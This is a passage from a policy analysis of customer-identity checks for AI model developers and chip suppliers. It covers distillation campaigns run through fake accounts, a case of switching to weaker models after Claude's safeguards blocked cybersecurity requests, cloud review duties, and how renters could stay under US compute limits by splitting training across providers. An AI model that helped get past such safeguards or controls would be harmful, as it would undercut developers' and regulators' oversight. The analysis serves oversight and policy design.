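A network of dating apps shows why the longer record is necessary. A studio in China advertised its service as fully human but used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Each conversation on its own looked like ordinary role-play with a chatbot. The fraud was in what the studio told its users and charged them for, which Anthropic could not see from a single conversation.

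The largest cases of customers hiding behind false accounts involve distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions, but most forbid others to distill them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

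The individual prompts could be harmless, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst. The campaigns were recognizable because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of accounts, aimed at the same narrow skill. Some accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests at coordinated times. To find out who was behind the campaigns, Anthropic compared internet addresses and technical data attached to the requests. Some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's requests followed its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of its traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

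Anthropic's September report attributes a later, larger campaign to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic shifted to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them and act against those accounts as a group.

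A limit on each account's use might have slowed Alibaba, but it would have missed Moonshot. In the same report, Anthropic describes how Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, fewer than many office workers send, so only a comparison between accounts could reveal what Moonshot was doing.

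These are one company's accounts of its competitors, and Anthropic also uses them to argue for export controls. Its totals have changed a lot. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* describes an earlier letter from Anthropic to US senators that gave 28.8 million exchanges for April to June. The two periods overlap only partly, so the letter was not necessarily wrong, but there is reason to treat the exact figures with some caution.

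The NSA, CISA and FBI have since made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six companies and say the Chinese government likely knew. Caixin Global (2026) reports these claims as allegations and notes that distillation can be a legitimate research technique. There seems to be good evidence that large networks of false accounts existed, but it is harder for outsiders to judge how much the copied answers improved any particular model.

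A KYC check that relies on proof of identity when an account opens can fail in several ways. Some of the accounts in these networks had false names. Others belonged to real companies whose access keys had been stolen, so a check on the account holder would have found nothing wrong. Resellers, sometimes called transfer stations, can also hide who is using the model. Anthropic found one relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, including someone writing a grant application for research on poxviruses. It also accuses MiniMax of running a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to its owner. In such cases, the developer has to work out who its customer is from how the account is used.

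### What the developer cannot see

A developer can compare requests from thousands of accounts, and customers often explain what they are trying to do. But the developer sees only how its own models are used, and only on machines that it or a partner runs.

Customers can therefore divide their work among rival developers. The US agencies warn that the companies they name spread requests over several developers, cloud providers and resellers so that nobody sees the whole operation. Anthropic says that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, first tried to get cybersecurity answers from Claude Fable. According to Anthropic, when Fable's safeguards interfered, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and to another US company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker protections.

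The developer also can't see what happens to an answer after sending it. If a customer uses the answers to train a model, it does so on its own chips or rented ones. Anthropic believes that Claude's answers helped to train several of Alibaba's Qwen models, but it had to infer this from the requests. A chip supplier or cloud provider might know about the training cluster but would have no reason to connect it with Claude.

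Releasing a model's weights (its parameters) limits the developer's checks more firmly, because people who download them can use the model without an account. The developer can't withdraw their copies, and its identity checks, request filters and bans only work on a service it controls. A developer can also train the model to refuse certain requests, but Ansari notes that fine-tuning, a small amount of further training, can remove this safeguard.

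If someone rents a hosted copy of the model, the host can still ask for identification and monitor requests. But customers can download the same weights, so a host with strict checks will mostly keep those who value convenience or lack suitable hardware.

Distillation can transfer capabilities from a closed model to an open one. If a company trains its own model on answers it obtained through false accounts and then publishes the weights, anyone can use those capabilities, usually without the original developer's safeguards. Closing the accounts may therefore not undo the developer's mistake in accepting the customer.

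For this reason, a developer should finish any review of dangerous capabilities before publishing a model's weights. Once the weights are public, officials can still use a KYC check to learn who trained the model, but not who is using it.

### When a cloud platform sells the model

Many businesses use a developer's model through a cloud company, so it can be unclear whose customers they are. Amazon offers Claude through its Bedrock service, and Google offers it on its own cloud. The customer pays the cloud company and agrees to both companies' terms.

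For most Claude models on Bedrock and Google's service, Anthropic's terms state that it has no access to customers' requests or Claude's answers. InfoQ (2026) considers this promise essential to getting corporate lawyers and security departments to accept Bedrock. Without access, Anthropic cannot look for misuse there, although it has the most experience of how people misuse Claude. Amazon or Google has to do so instead, and neither can compare its own customers with those who buy directly from Anthropic.

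AWS, Amazon's cloud business, collects some information for Anthropic. Before using a Claude model for the first time, customers must submit a form describing how they plan to use it, although one of Bedrock's connection points does not require this. The form creates a record but is hardly a review, because customers get access immediately after submitting it. Classmethod's guide to the form, *Bedrock で Anthropic にユースケースを送信する方法を教えてください*, quotes Amazon's statement to that effect.

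Since releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic has applied its rules on keeping and reviewing requests to its strongest ("covered") models on every platform, so data from those models leaves Amazon's system. ConductAtlas (2026) reports that in a newer service, Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic processes the requests itself and customers must accept Anthropic's terms. The table shows how the responsibilities differ.

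| How the customer buys | Who bills the customer | Who can review requests |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, within its agreement with the customer |
| Most Claude models on Bedrock or Google's cloud | The cloud company | The cloud company, within its own terms |
| Covered models on the same services | The cloud company | Anthropic, by default |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Amazon | Anthropic |

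The second row is the weak one because Amazon knows who pays for the account, while Anthropic knows which patterns suggest a copying campaign or a relay. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that networks of fake accounts were already spreading their traffic across its own service and cloud platforms. The companies can reduce the problem by sharing technical signs of abuse, which Anthropic says it does with cloud providers and other developers. A contract should also state which company checks ownership. Otherwise, Anthropic may assume that Amazon has traced the customer's parent company when Amazon has only confirmed that the customer pays its bills.

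### The privacy of requests

Requests to a model can contain a company's code, its contracts and its employees' medical questions, while a record of chip-hours may reveal the company's plans only in outline. Ansari observes that monitoring individual requests, unlike monitoring training runs, directly affects users' privacy.

Anthropic's investigation of Moonshot shows how much a developer can learn. Moonshot's customers, who had no agreement with Anthropic, thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. In the requests Moonshot passed on to it, Anthropic found security-camera records tracking one person around Chengdu and working passwords from several large Chinese companies, and it published descriptions of both. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It argues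 that developers can give early warning of threats that governments can't see. But a scientist with a harmless project might reasonably object to a US company searching her work because of her employer.

Identity checks make this worse because they can attach a real name to the requests. BlueDot Impact notes that people increasingly use AI as a therapist or close friend, but that these conversations hardly need a model with dangerous capabilities. The obvious solution is to reserve the strictest checks for those capabilities, but Anthropic's 30-day rule depends on the model, not the subject of the conversation. Someone who discusses a divorce with Fable 5.2 comes under the same default as someone who asks it to test a bank's security.

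TechRadar found that some users also worry about what will happen to their passports and driving licenses. Anthropic says that Persona keeps the images and may use them only for verification and fraud prevention. It also says that it doesn't train its own models on the images and looks at them only when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Having Persona keep the images limits the number of copies, but a thief who broke into Persona's systems could still find them all in one place.

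Businesses have objected more to having their requests stored. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's plan to let them keep the monitoring records in cloud storage they control, while Anthropic's systems would still look for misuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the same controls will be available through cloud partners, and that fully automated review will be an option. According to The Stack, OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August 2026. Anthropic planned to phase in its version from the autumn. In the meantime, it offered some customers an exemption from storage but kept its real-time filters in place.

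This is a sensible compromise for a bank or hospital that the developer has already identified. The developer can detect a stolen key or a dishonest employee without keeping its own archive of confidential files. It would work poorly for a new reseller with unknown owners, because the customer under suspicion would hold the evidence. How much privacy a developer can safely offer therefore depends partly on how well it has checked the customer.

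Some honest customers will still lose their accounts. A traveler using a VPN may look like someone hiding their location, and a company testing a new product may send thousands of similar prompts. Anthropic offers an appeal form to people it has banned. An official judging the check would also want to know how many appeals succeed and how long they take.

### The five questions in each position

| Question | The developer as purchaser | The developer as seller |
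|---|---|---|
| What fact must the check establish? | No training run above the threshold goes unreported during the year | No barred or malicious customer gets help from a hosted model while its account is open |
| Who observes it directly? | The developer, which plans the run | The developer sees requests and answers, unless a cloud platform keeps them; only the customer knows for certain who is asking |
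| Can the purchaser falsify it? | Yes, because the developer is the purchaser and keeps the logs; model files and bills for chips are harder to fake | It can fake its identity and location; hiding a large pattern of requests takes many accounts |
| Can this party refuse or stop? | It can cancel its own run but has little reason to, so a regulator's penalties matter more | It can block a request or close an account at once; the customer may return under another name or use a different model |
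| What does a partial check add? | A cheap register of runs by developers that obey the law | It stops careless misuse and makes copying more expensive, at some cost in privacy and mistaken bans |

Developers should file the reports for a register of large training runs, and an auditor should compare their figures with evidence that other companies hold. Developers should also run the main check on misuse of hosted models, except where a cloud platform doesn't share the requests with them and has to run the check itself.

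Anthropic has a commercial reason to look for distillation, because it loses business to copies of its models. It has less to gain from investigating a paying customer that harms only other people, like the dating-app studio. Outside pressure, such as a legal duty or an audit, is more useful in those cases.

Neither position gives a developer much power to enforce export controls on chips. If Anthropic discovered that the Singapore subsidiary had a Chinese parent, it could close the account the same day, but the 800 H100s in Malaysia would keep running.

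## Requiring suppliers to check their customers' customers

Only the Malaysian data center operator can cut off the Singapore subsidiary's 800 H100s, and it lives on the rent and has little to fear from US regulators. In November 2026, the US government tried to reach operators like this one through the companies that sell them hardware. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier of advanced accelerators has to look into a foreign data center's customers before it ships anything there. This is an interim final rule, which binds companies at once while the agency collects comments. It took effect on 19 November. (Readers will find "super intelligence" where they expect "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the government's vocabulary.)

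### Renting what the law forbade buying

Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a US license to ship advanced accelerators to a restricted-country company anywhere in the world. The Singapore subsidiary therefore could not buy H100s unless the supplier had a license, but it seemed able to rent them. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that rentals fell outside the export rules.

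The Wall Street Journal described one such rental in November 2025. Nvidia supplied the server maker Aivres, which sold 32 racks containing about 2,300 Blackwell accelerators to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. The racks went to a data center in Jakarta, and the customer for their computing time was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. Neither sale was to a Chinese company, and INF Tech could use the chips without bringing them into China. Each rack has a TPP of about 2.6 million, so the 32 racks total about 83 million.

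According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new rule is meant to bring controls on remote access closer to those on shipping. In the rule itself, BIS argues that companies from restricted countries could use large amounts of rented computing to train and run models for developing weapons, spying on or disrupting computer networks, or spreading disinformation.

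### When a supplier needs a license

The main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. It covers advanced accelerators, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Many US export controls don't apply to a foreign product if US parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that section 744.24 has no such minimum, so a foreign server maker can't avoid the rule by building US chips into its own machines.

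A supplier needs a license if it knows that the items are going to a foreign data center that gives or will give restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS calculates this "aggregate TPP" by adding up the TPP of the accelerators involved. National Law Review gives an H100's TPP as 15,832, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit, but only 334 of the newer B200s, or five racks like those in Jakarta. The Malaysian operator would have to take 43 accelerators away from the Singapore subsidiary to get below the limit.

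The limit depends on how much computing restricted-country companies can use at the data center, whatever the size of the shipment. If an operator already rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, a supplier that knows this would need a license to send the operator 50 more, even if a local hospital would use them. One large Chinese tenant could therefore delay all of an operator's chip shipments.

It is less clear whether BIS adds different tenants' chips together. The rule's preamble (the explanation before the legal text) refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, and law firms' summaries vary in the same way. If BIS adds them together, two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 H100s each would put an operator over the limit. An operator near the limit would be wise to assume that BIS does this until it clarifies the rule.

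An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a tenant over several buildings. BIS counts data centers together if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system, even if the only link between them is digital. Sites that run separately probably don't count together just because they have the same owner. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to keep restricted-country customers' computing separate from everyone else's.

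The rule can apply even if the supplier isn't certain about the tenants. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness of a high probability. The test applies at the time of the transaction, so if the supplier checked properly and the Chinese tenant arrived six months later, the operator must get the license.

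BIS imposes that duty by treating a change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", even when no chip moves. If an operator starts giving restricted-country companies more than 12 million TPP, it needs a license, even if it bought its accelerators lawfully from a seller who didn't know this would happen. WilmerHale notes that foreign data centers run by US companies are not exempt.

Operators that were already over the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Applying by then may not be enough, because BIS must have granted the license by that date and it reviews each case individually. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that it is unclear which arrangements qualify for the 90 days. A contract signed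 in October for service starting in January could be one of the unclear cases.

BIS made one exclusion, for commercial recommender systems that do nothing except rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that the exclusion requires a report to BIS and doesn't cover systems that include generative models. A Chinese video company could therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Japan for a system that ranks clips, but not for one that also writes captions. The operator would find it difficult to confirm how the chips are used, and a dishonest tenant has a strong incentive to call its training cluster a recommender system.

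A separate part of the rule requires a license for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, which the rule's summary omits, probably because BIS restored older license requirements for several groups of countries at the same time. For new shipments, section 744.24 therefore matters most in places such as Japan, where the destination alone doesn't require a license.

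### What the supplier has to collect

The look-through check is in Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1). To show that it lacks knowledge of a prohibited use, a supplier must get information about the data center's KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether any of the data center's customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by people or companies in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

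The license requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, but the supplier's check has to cover other ownership too. The supplier has to record a Singapore company with a 15 percent shareholder in Shanghai, for example, even though that company may well need no license. According to National Law Review, BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spinoffs. A Chinese company could move its headquarters to Singapore on paper while the same people kept control.

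If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier has to resolve the doubt before going ahead. BIS's May 2025 guidance had already listed a cloud provider's failure to confirm where its users were headquartered as a red flag. The presumption makes such a failure much more serious, because a supplier can no longer gain anything by not asking.

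Suppose a cloud provider in Osaka orders more servers. The supplier asks about the provider's customers and learns that the Singapore subsidiary has a Chinese parent and rents 500 H100s from the provider, or about 7.9 million TPP. A reseller rents another 400. If BIS adds tenants together, the provider will exceed the limit once more than 257 of the reseller's H100s go to restricted-country companies. The provider asks the reseller who its customers are, but the reseller declines to name them.

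The cloud provider now cannot provide the information, so the supplier is presumed to know of a violation because of a refusal two contracts away. The supplier can apply for a license, turn down the order or try to resolve the doubt. The cloud provider might help by limiting the reseller's contract to 250 accelerators, which would resolve the question of numbers without revealing any names.

Even a complete list of tenants may not be enough. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for restricted-country companies. A Japanese start-up could rent 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese car maker, and neither its name nor its ownership would reveal this, so the operator has to ask what work the start-up does and for whom. The summaries leave some doubt about the rule's scope,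 for example whether a developer that only sells answers from a hosted model is providing a model.

The table shows who has which duties. It draws partly on National Law Review, which describes the notice that suppliers must give.

| Company | Duty | When |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of accelerators or servers | Obtain and keep evidence of the data center's customer checks, and apply for a license if it knows of a restricted use | Before each shipment |
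| Supplier shipping without a license | Tell the buyer that a later change to a restricted use requires a license, and that it must follow BIS's KYC guidance | With the shipment |
| Foreign data center operator | Check its customers, including their owners, and get a license before exceeding the limit | For as long as it has the accelerators |
| Foreign operator already over the limit | Get a license or reduce the access | By 17 February 2027 |
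| Operator of a data center in the United States | None under section 744.24 | |

The last row follows from the scope of section 744.24, which covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. A chip in a Texas data center has been through none of these. The Singapore subsidiary could therefore rent 800 H100s in Texas without triggering the rule, but renting them in Osaka would trigger it. The 2024 proposal to make US cloud providers identify their foreign customers would have closed part of this gap.

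### The older control and the 50 percent reading

BIS maintains that some of these rentals were illegal long before November 2026. It cites an October 2023 control, section 744.23(a)(3), which required a license to export advanced accelerators to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country.

BIS moved this license requirement to section 742.6 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip licensing (Holland & Knight, 2026). When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, companies wondered whether the older requirement still applied. A year later, BIS said that it did because it predated the Diffusion Rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026).

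BIS went further in the November rule. WilmerHale quotes BIS as saying that the older control already covers a restricted-country company that is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center. BIS defines this as using more than 50 percent of the total compute. It also wants companies that have violated this requirement to report themselves.

The 50 percent test and the 12 million TPP limit catch different rentals, as the table shows. All the accelerators in the table are H100s, and the tenant is a single company from a restricted country.

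| Rental | Section 744.24 | Older control, as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 800 of 800 in Malaysia | Applies | Applies |
| 800 of 10,000 in Malaysia | Applies | Doesn't apply (8 percent) |
| 300 of 400 in Malaysia | Doesn't apply (4.7 million TPP) | Applies (75 percent) |
| 800 of 800 in Texas | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

The Malaysian operator is in the first row. If the server maker knew in 2025 that all 800 accelerators were for the Singapore subsidiary, BIS could now argue that the original sale required a license.

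Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS's) statements about past deployments contestable, and a good deal of evidence supports the companies. The 2023 control did not mention rentals, and BIS had twice told companies that providing computing capacity fell outside the regulations. BIS also asked for public comments when it introduced the control in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Heim and Egan used theirs to recommend ways of controlling rentals, which suggests that even specialists did not think the control already restricted them.

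BIS's reading is most convincing for a data center built for one tenant. If an exporter knew that an Indonesian company was buying 2,000 accelerators only to rent them all to a company in Shanghai, the exporter could reasonably have seen that the chips were "for" the Shanghai company. The reading is less convincing for a general cloud service where a Chinese customer happened to use 51 percent of the capacity. The phrase "for an entity" doesn't suggest a threshold of one half, and a supplier in 2024 would have had little reason to ask what share each tenant used.

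Companies now face a difficult decision about whether to report themselves. Voluntary disclosure usually earns lenient treatment, but a company may be admitting to something that a court would not consider a violation.

### What the supplier's file is worth

The look-through check has to establish that companies from restricted countries don't have access to more than 12 million TPP at a particular data center. The supplier has to establish this for the day of the sale, but the government wants it to stay true for as long as the accelerators are running.

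The supplier relies on the operator to report how many accelerators each tenant uses and who owns the tenant. The operator can count the accelerators itself, but it has to ask the tenant about ownership. If the Singapore subsidiary gives the operator a false ownership chart, the operator and the supplier may both record it accurately and still pass false information to BIS. The same thing happened at the MIT gateway, where data that was already wrong passed the check on each link.

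By the end-to-end argument, the operator should do the check, and a check by the supplier is at best a partial aid. But the supplier has leverage over foreign operators that BIS lacks. US officials can't easily inspect or fine a company in Johor or Osaka, but that company will want new accelerators when its competitors get them. If the supplier can't ship them without the operator's evidence, the operator has a commercial reason to check its tenants. The rule is meant to give the supplier, which can refuse to ship, the operator's knowledge of those tenants.

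A supplier has the most leverage just before a sale. An operator planning to double its capacity every year will probably cooperate, but one that has all the accelerators it wants can ignore its supplier for several years. It may also buy from a less careful reseller. BIS has also tried to pressure governments by warning that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. It could also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List.

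Copied paperwork is a more ordinary problem. An operator can get a well-written KYC policy from a law firm in a week, but the policy won't show whether anyone follows it. The supplier could learn more by comparing its sales with the operator's tenant list. If it has sold the operator 1,000 accelerators and the list accounts for 600, it should ask about the other 400. It could also look up the owners of a few large tenants itself in a company registry. Neither check would expose a skilled front company, but both make it harder for an operator to leave a tenant off the list.

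A new data center may have no tenants when it orders its accelerators, so the supplier can only examine how the operator plans to screen them. Even a full tenant list soon goes out of date, because operators buy hardware every year or two but may sign new tenants every month. If a supplier ships in January and the Singapore subsidiary becomes a tenant in March, the supplier's records will still show no problem.

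BIS relies on the operator to apply for a license when its tenants change, but an operator that wants to keep a profitable customer might not apply. Suppliers can reduce this risk by requiring regular tenant updates in the sales contract and refusing later orders if the updates stop. Nvidia's planned inspections and location checks don't identify tenants, so they can't replace these updates.

The file also creates evidence for investigators. An operator that wrote "no Chinese tenants" while billing one will have trouble explaining that later. The supplier may also notice patterns that no single operator can see, such as the same Singapore subsidiary appearing on tenant lists in Osaka, Frankfurt and Sydney.

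The look-through check therefore seems worth having for foreign operators that US authorities can't otherwise reach, as long as nobody treats the supplier's file as proof. It adds much less when a large US cloud company runs the foreign data center, because BIS can already demand that company's records and penalize it directly.

### Legal authority, cost and customer lists

WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology, but a company that rents out computing time may not be exporting or transferring any of these. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently believing that it needed the legislation. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its publication, which WilmerHale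 takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of the existing ones. The control attaches the license requirement to the accelerators rather than the rental, and export law has long restricted what buyers may do with sensitive goods. This argument is strong for new shipments, because BIS can tell a US supplier not to send chips for a forbidden use, but weaker for an operator that bought its accelerators lawfully in 2024 and has only signed a new tenant since. WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licenses under the 90-day provision would lift.

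The bill BIS supported is the Remote Access Security Act. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that it would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. This would remove much of the doubt about BIS's authority. It might also let BIS cover data centers in the United States, since the controls would apply to remote access itself rather than to an export or transfer.

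The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) lists two Republicans and two Democrats as backers of the Senate version. The bill had not become law by 18 November, and if Congress does not pass it before a new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

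The cost of the rule depends on how many customers an operator has. Egan and Heim's scheme would have required full checks only on the few customers near a very high threshold. Under section 744.24, if BIS adds tenants together, 100 Chinese companies with eight H100s each would together exceed the limit, just as one company with 800 would. An operator with thousands of small customers might therefore have to check the owners of nearly all of them.

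Operators might not have to check every tenant. If an operator has 10,000 H100s and has verified the tenants of 9,300, the remaining 700 can't exceed the limit even if all their users are Chinese. BIS hasn't confirmed that it would accept this reasoning, and Note 3 refers to "any" of the data center's customers. It would be sensible to ask BIS in the comments to accept it.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that operators may also lack the right, under existing contracts, to the information they need about their customers' customers. A tenant with two years left on its lease has little reason to agree to answer new questions, especially if a truthful answer would end the lease. The operator could lose either the tenant's rent or its own supply of new accelerators. Katten notes that the companies financing data centers face the same risk.

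Confidentiality is a more serious objection than the paperwork. An operator's list of large tenants, with the number of accelerators each uses, is valuable to competitors, and some suppliers are competitors. Nvidia has also rented out computing time, so Google would probably not want to give Nvidia a list of its biggest cloud customers.

A less intrusive arrangement could follow the banking rules. A bank that lets a foreign bank's clients use an account must satisfy itself that the foreign bank has checked them and can provide the results on request, so it doesn't need every client's file in advance. Suppliers of accelerators could similarly use an independent auditor, who would examine the tenant list, tell the supplier only whether restricted-country companies were above or below the limit, and keep the names for BIS. BIS might accept this because the standard in Note 3 is "sufficient information"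 about the data center's checks, but it has not yet approved such an arrangement.

BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but companies have to comply in the meantime. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), published on 3 December, still describes the rule as BIS first issued it. Operators that were over the limit in November will have less than a month between the end of the comment period and their 17 February deadline, so they will probably have to decide whether to apply before BIS answers the comments.

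## Setting the threshold and combining records from several sellers

The November 2026 rule limits how much computing power restricted-country companies can use at one data center, or at several linked ones, but not how long they can use it. A company can also stay below 12 million TPP at each data center by renting from several unconnected ones. How much these gaps matter depends on what a government counts and whose records it combines.

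### What to count

A threshold could apply to the number of accelerators a company buys, the TPP it can use at one time, the hours of computing it uses, or the FLOP in a single training run. Different sellers can measure each of these.

| Unit | Who can measure it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators sold | The supplier | Who uses them and for how long; how fast each type is |
| TPP made available | The cloud provider, for each renter | How long the access lasts |
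| Accelerator-hours | The cloud provider | What the work was for |
| FLOP in one training run | The developer | Use of the finished model, and work on other companies' models |

A plain count of accelerators goes out of date fastest. It takes 758 H100s to exceed 12 million TPP, but National Law Review (2026) calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s are enough. A limit of 758 chips of any type would therefore allow a buyer of B300s more than three times the TPP of a buyer of H100s.

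A limit set in TPP accounts for the type of chip but not for how long it is rented. A company that rents 7,000 H100s for nine days exceeds the limit and one that rents 700 for 90 days does not, although both use about 1.5 million accelerator-hours. A limit on accelerator-hours would treat both companies the same.

Egan and Heim based their threshold on total FLOP, calculated from the customer's bill, but the bill also covers experiments and failed attempts. They estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run. A customer that has used 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore have used only 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the final run.

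Egan and Heim expected most customers to use far less than their threshold and a few leading developers to use far more. That is plausible for a threshold set at the largest training runs, but many ordinary companies and universities could reach 12 million TPP, so a provider will have more customers close to that threshold.

A threshold for training runs also misses inference. Ansari warns that many small deployments of a model in different places may together use as much compute as one large deployment, without any of them crossing a threshold. Counting accelerator-hours would include this use if someone added up the hours across deployments.

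### Converting 12 million TPP into FLOP

Comparing the US limit with a threshold for training runs requires assuming a number format and a level of efficiency. The calculation below is for H100s using 16-bit arithmetic.

1. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them are just below the limit and 758 are just above it.
2. Dividing 12 million by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, at full speed.
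3. At 40 percent of full speed, this falls to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.
4. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so the chips perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.
5. At the same rate, they reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 386 days.

The 40 percent is an assumption. At 30 percent the chips would need 514 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 50 percent, 309 days. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could halve these times without changing the chips' TPP, because the bit length also halves.

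Dividing by 16 also gives the wrong answer for some newer chips. A B300 gets its high TPP from 4-bit arithmetic, which is mainly useful for inference. Both 223 B300s and 758 H100s have just over 12 million TPP, but the B300s are about a third slower in 16-bit arithmetic.

The next table applies the same assumptions to two other US limits. The first comes from the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that suppliers could have sent each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, in any number of shipments. The second is the reporting threshold for clusters in the revoked Executive Order 14110, 10²⁰ operations a second. The last two columns show how long hardware at each limit would take to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the order's threshold of 10²⁶.

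| Limit | TPP | H100s | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule | 12 million | 758 | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| Diffusion Rule, yearly allowance | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 172 days | 4.7 years |
| Executive Order 14110, cluster | 1.6 billion | 101,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

The November limit is therefore strict if a company has access to only one data center. A company just below the limit would need more than a year to reach the EU threshold, but could train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example in about eight months.

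### One purchaser and five providers

Suppose the Singapore subsidiary gives up its cluster in Malaysia and rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers in other countries. Each provider makes about 11.1 million TPP available, which is below the limit as long as the provider has no other restricted-country customers. In total, the subsidiary has 3,500 H100s and 55.4 million TPP. If the chips worked as one cluster at 40 percent of full speed, they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 84 days. Each provider would bill for about 1.4 million accelerator-hours, a fifth of the run.

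The rule adds together "linked data centers", but it is doubtful that these five would count. The subsidiary's training program would arguably make them share resources and workloads as the rule describes. But the definition that Legal 500 quotes refers to networking infrastructure that makes several sites work "as a unified whole", which seems to describe an operator that runs them as one service. Holland & Knight reads it as covering sites that operate as a single pooled resource. Here, only the customer's software connects the providers' chips.

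Even if the data centers counted as linked, each provider would probably not know it. The license requirement depends on knowledge, and a provider that has never heard of the other four has no reason to add their chips to its own. The subsidiary knows about all five but is unlikely to volunteer the information. Morrison Foerster lists both the threshold and the method of adding up sites as subjects for public comments. Companies could ask BIS in their comments whether a customer's own software can link two data centers.

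A supplier that sold servers to several of the providers might notice the subsidiary's name on their customer lists. The subsidiary's bank would see payments to five cloud companies but would have little reason to find them suspicious. Each provider could see regular traffic between its own chips and four outside addresses. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a July 2025 paper, suggests looking for this kind of traffic but concludes that it would be hard to interpret unless providers shared information.

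### Training at separate sites

In ordinary training, accelerators often exchange results every few seconds, and an internet connection between two cities is usually too slow for this. Low-communication methods give each site its own copy of the model and a share of the data. The sites train their copies separately for many steps, then combine the changes and continue from the new version.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet. The sites synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and the developers could have made the interval longer to hide the pattern. One copy of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter is 140 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send this in just under two minutes, so the connection might be idle for most of a 38-minute interval.

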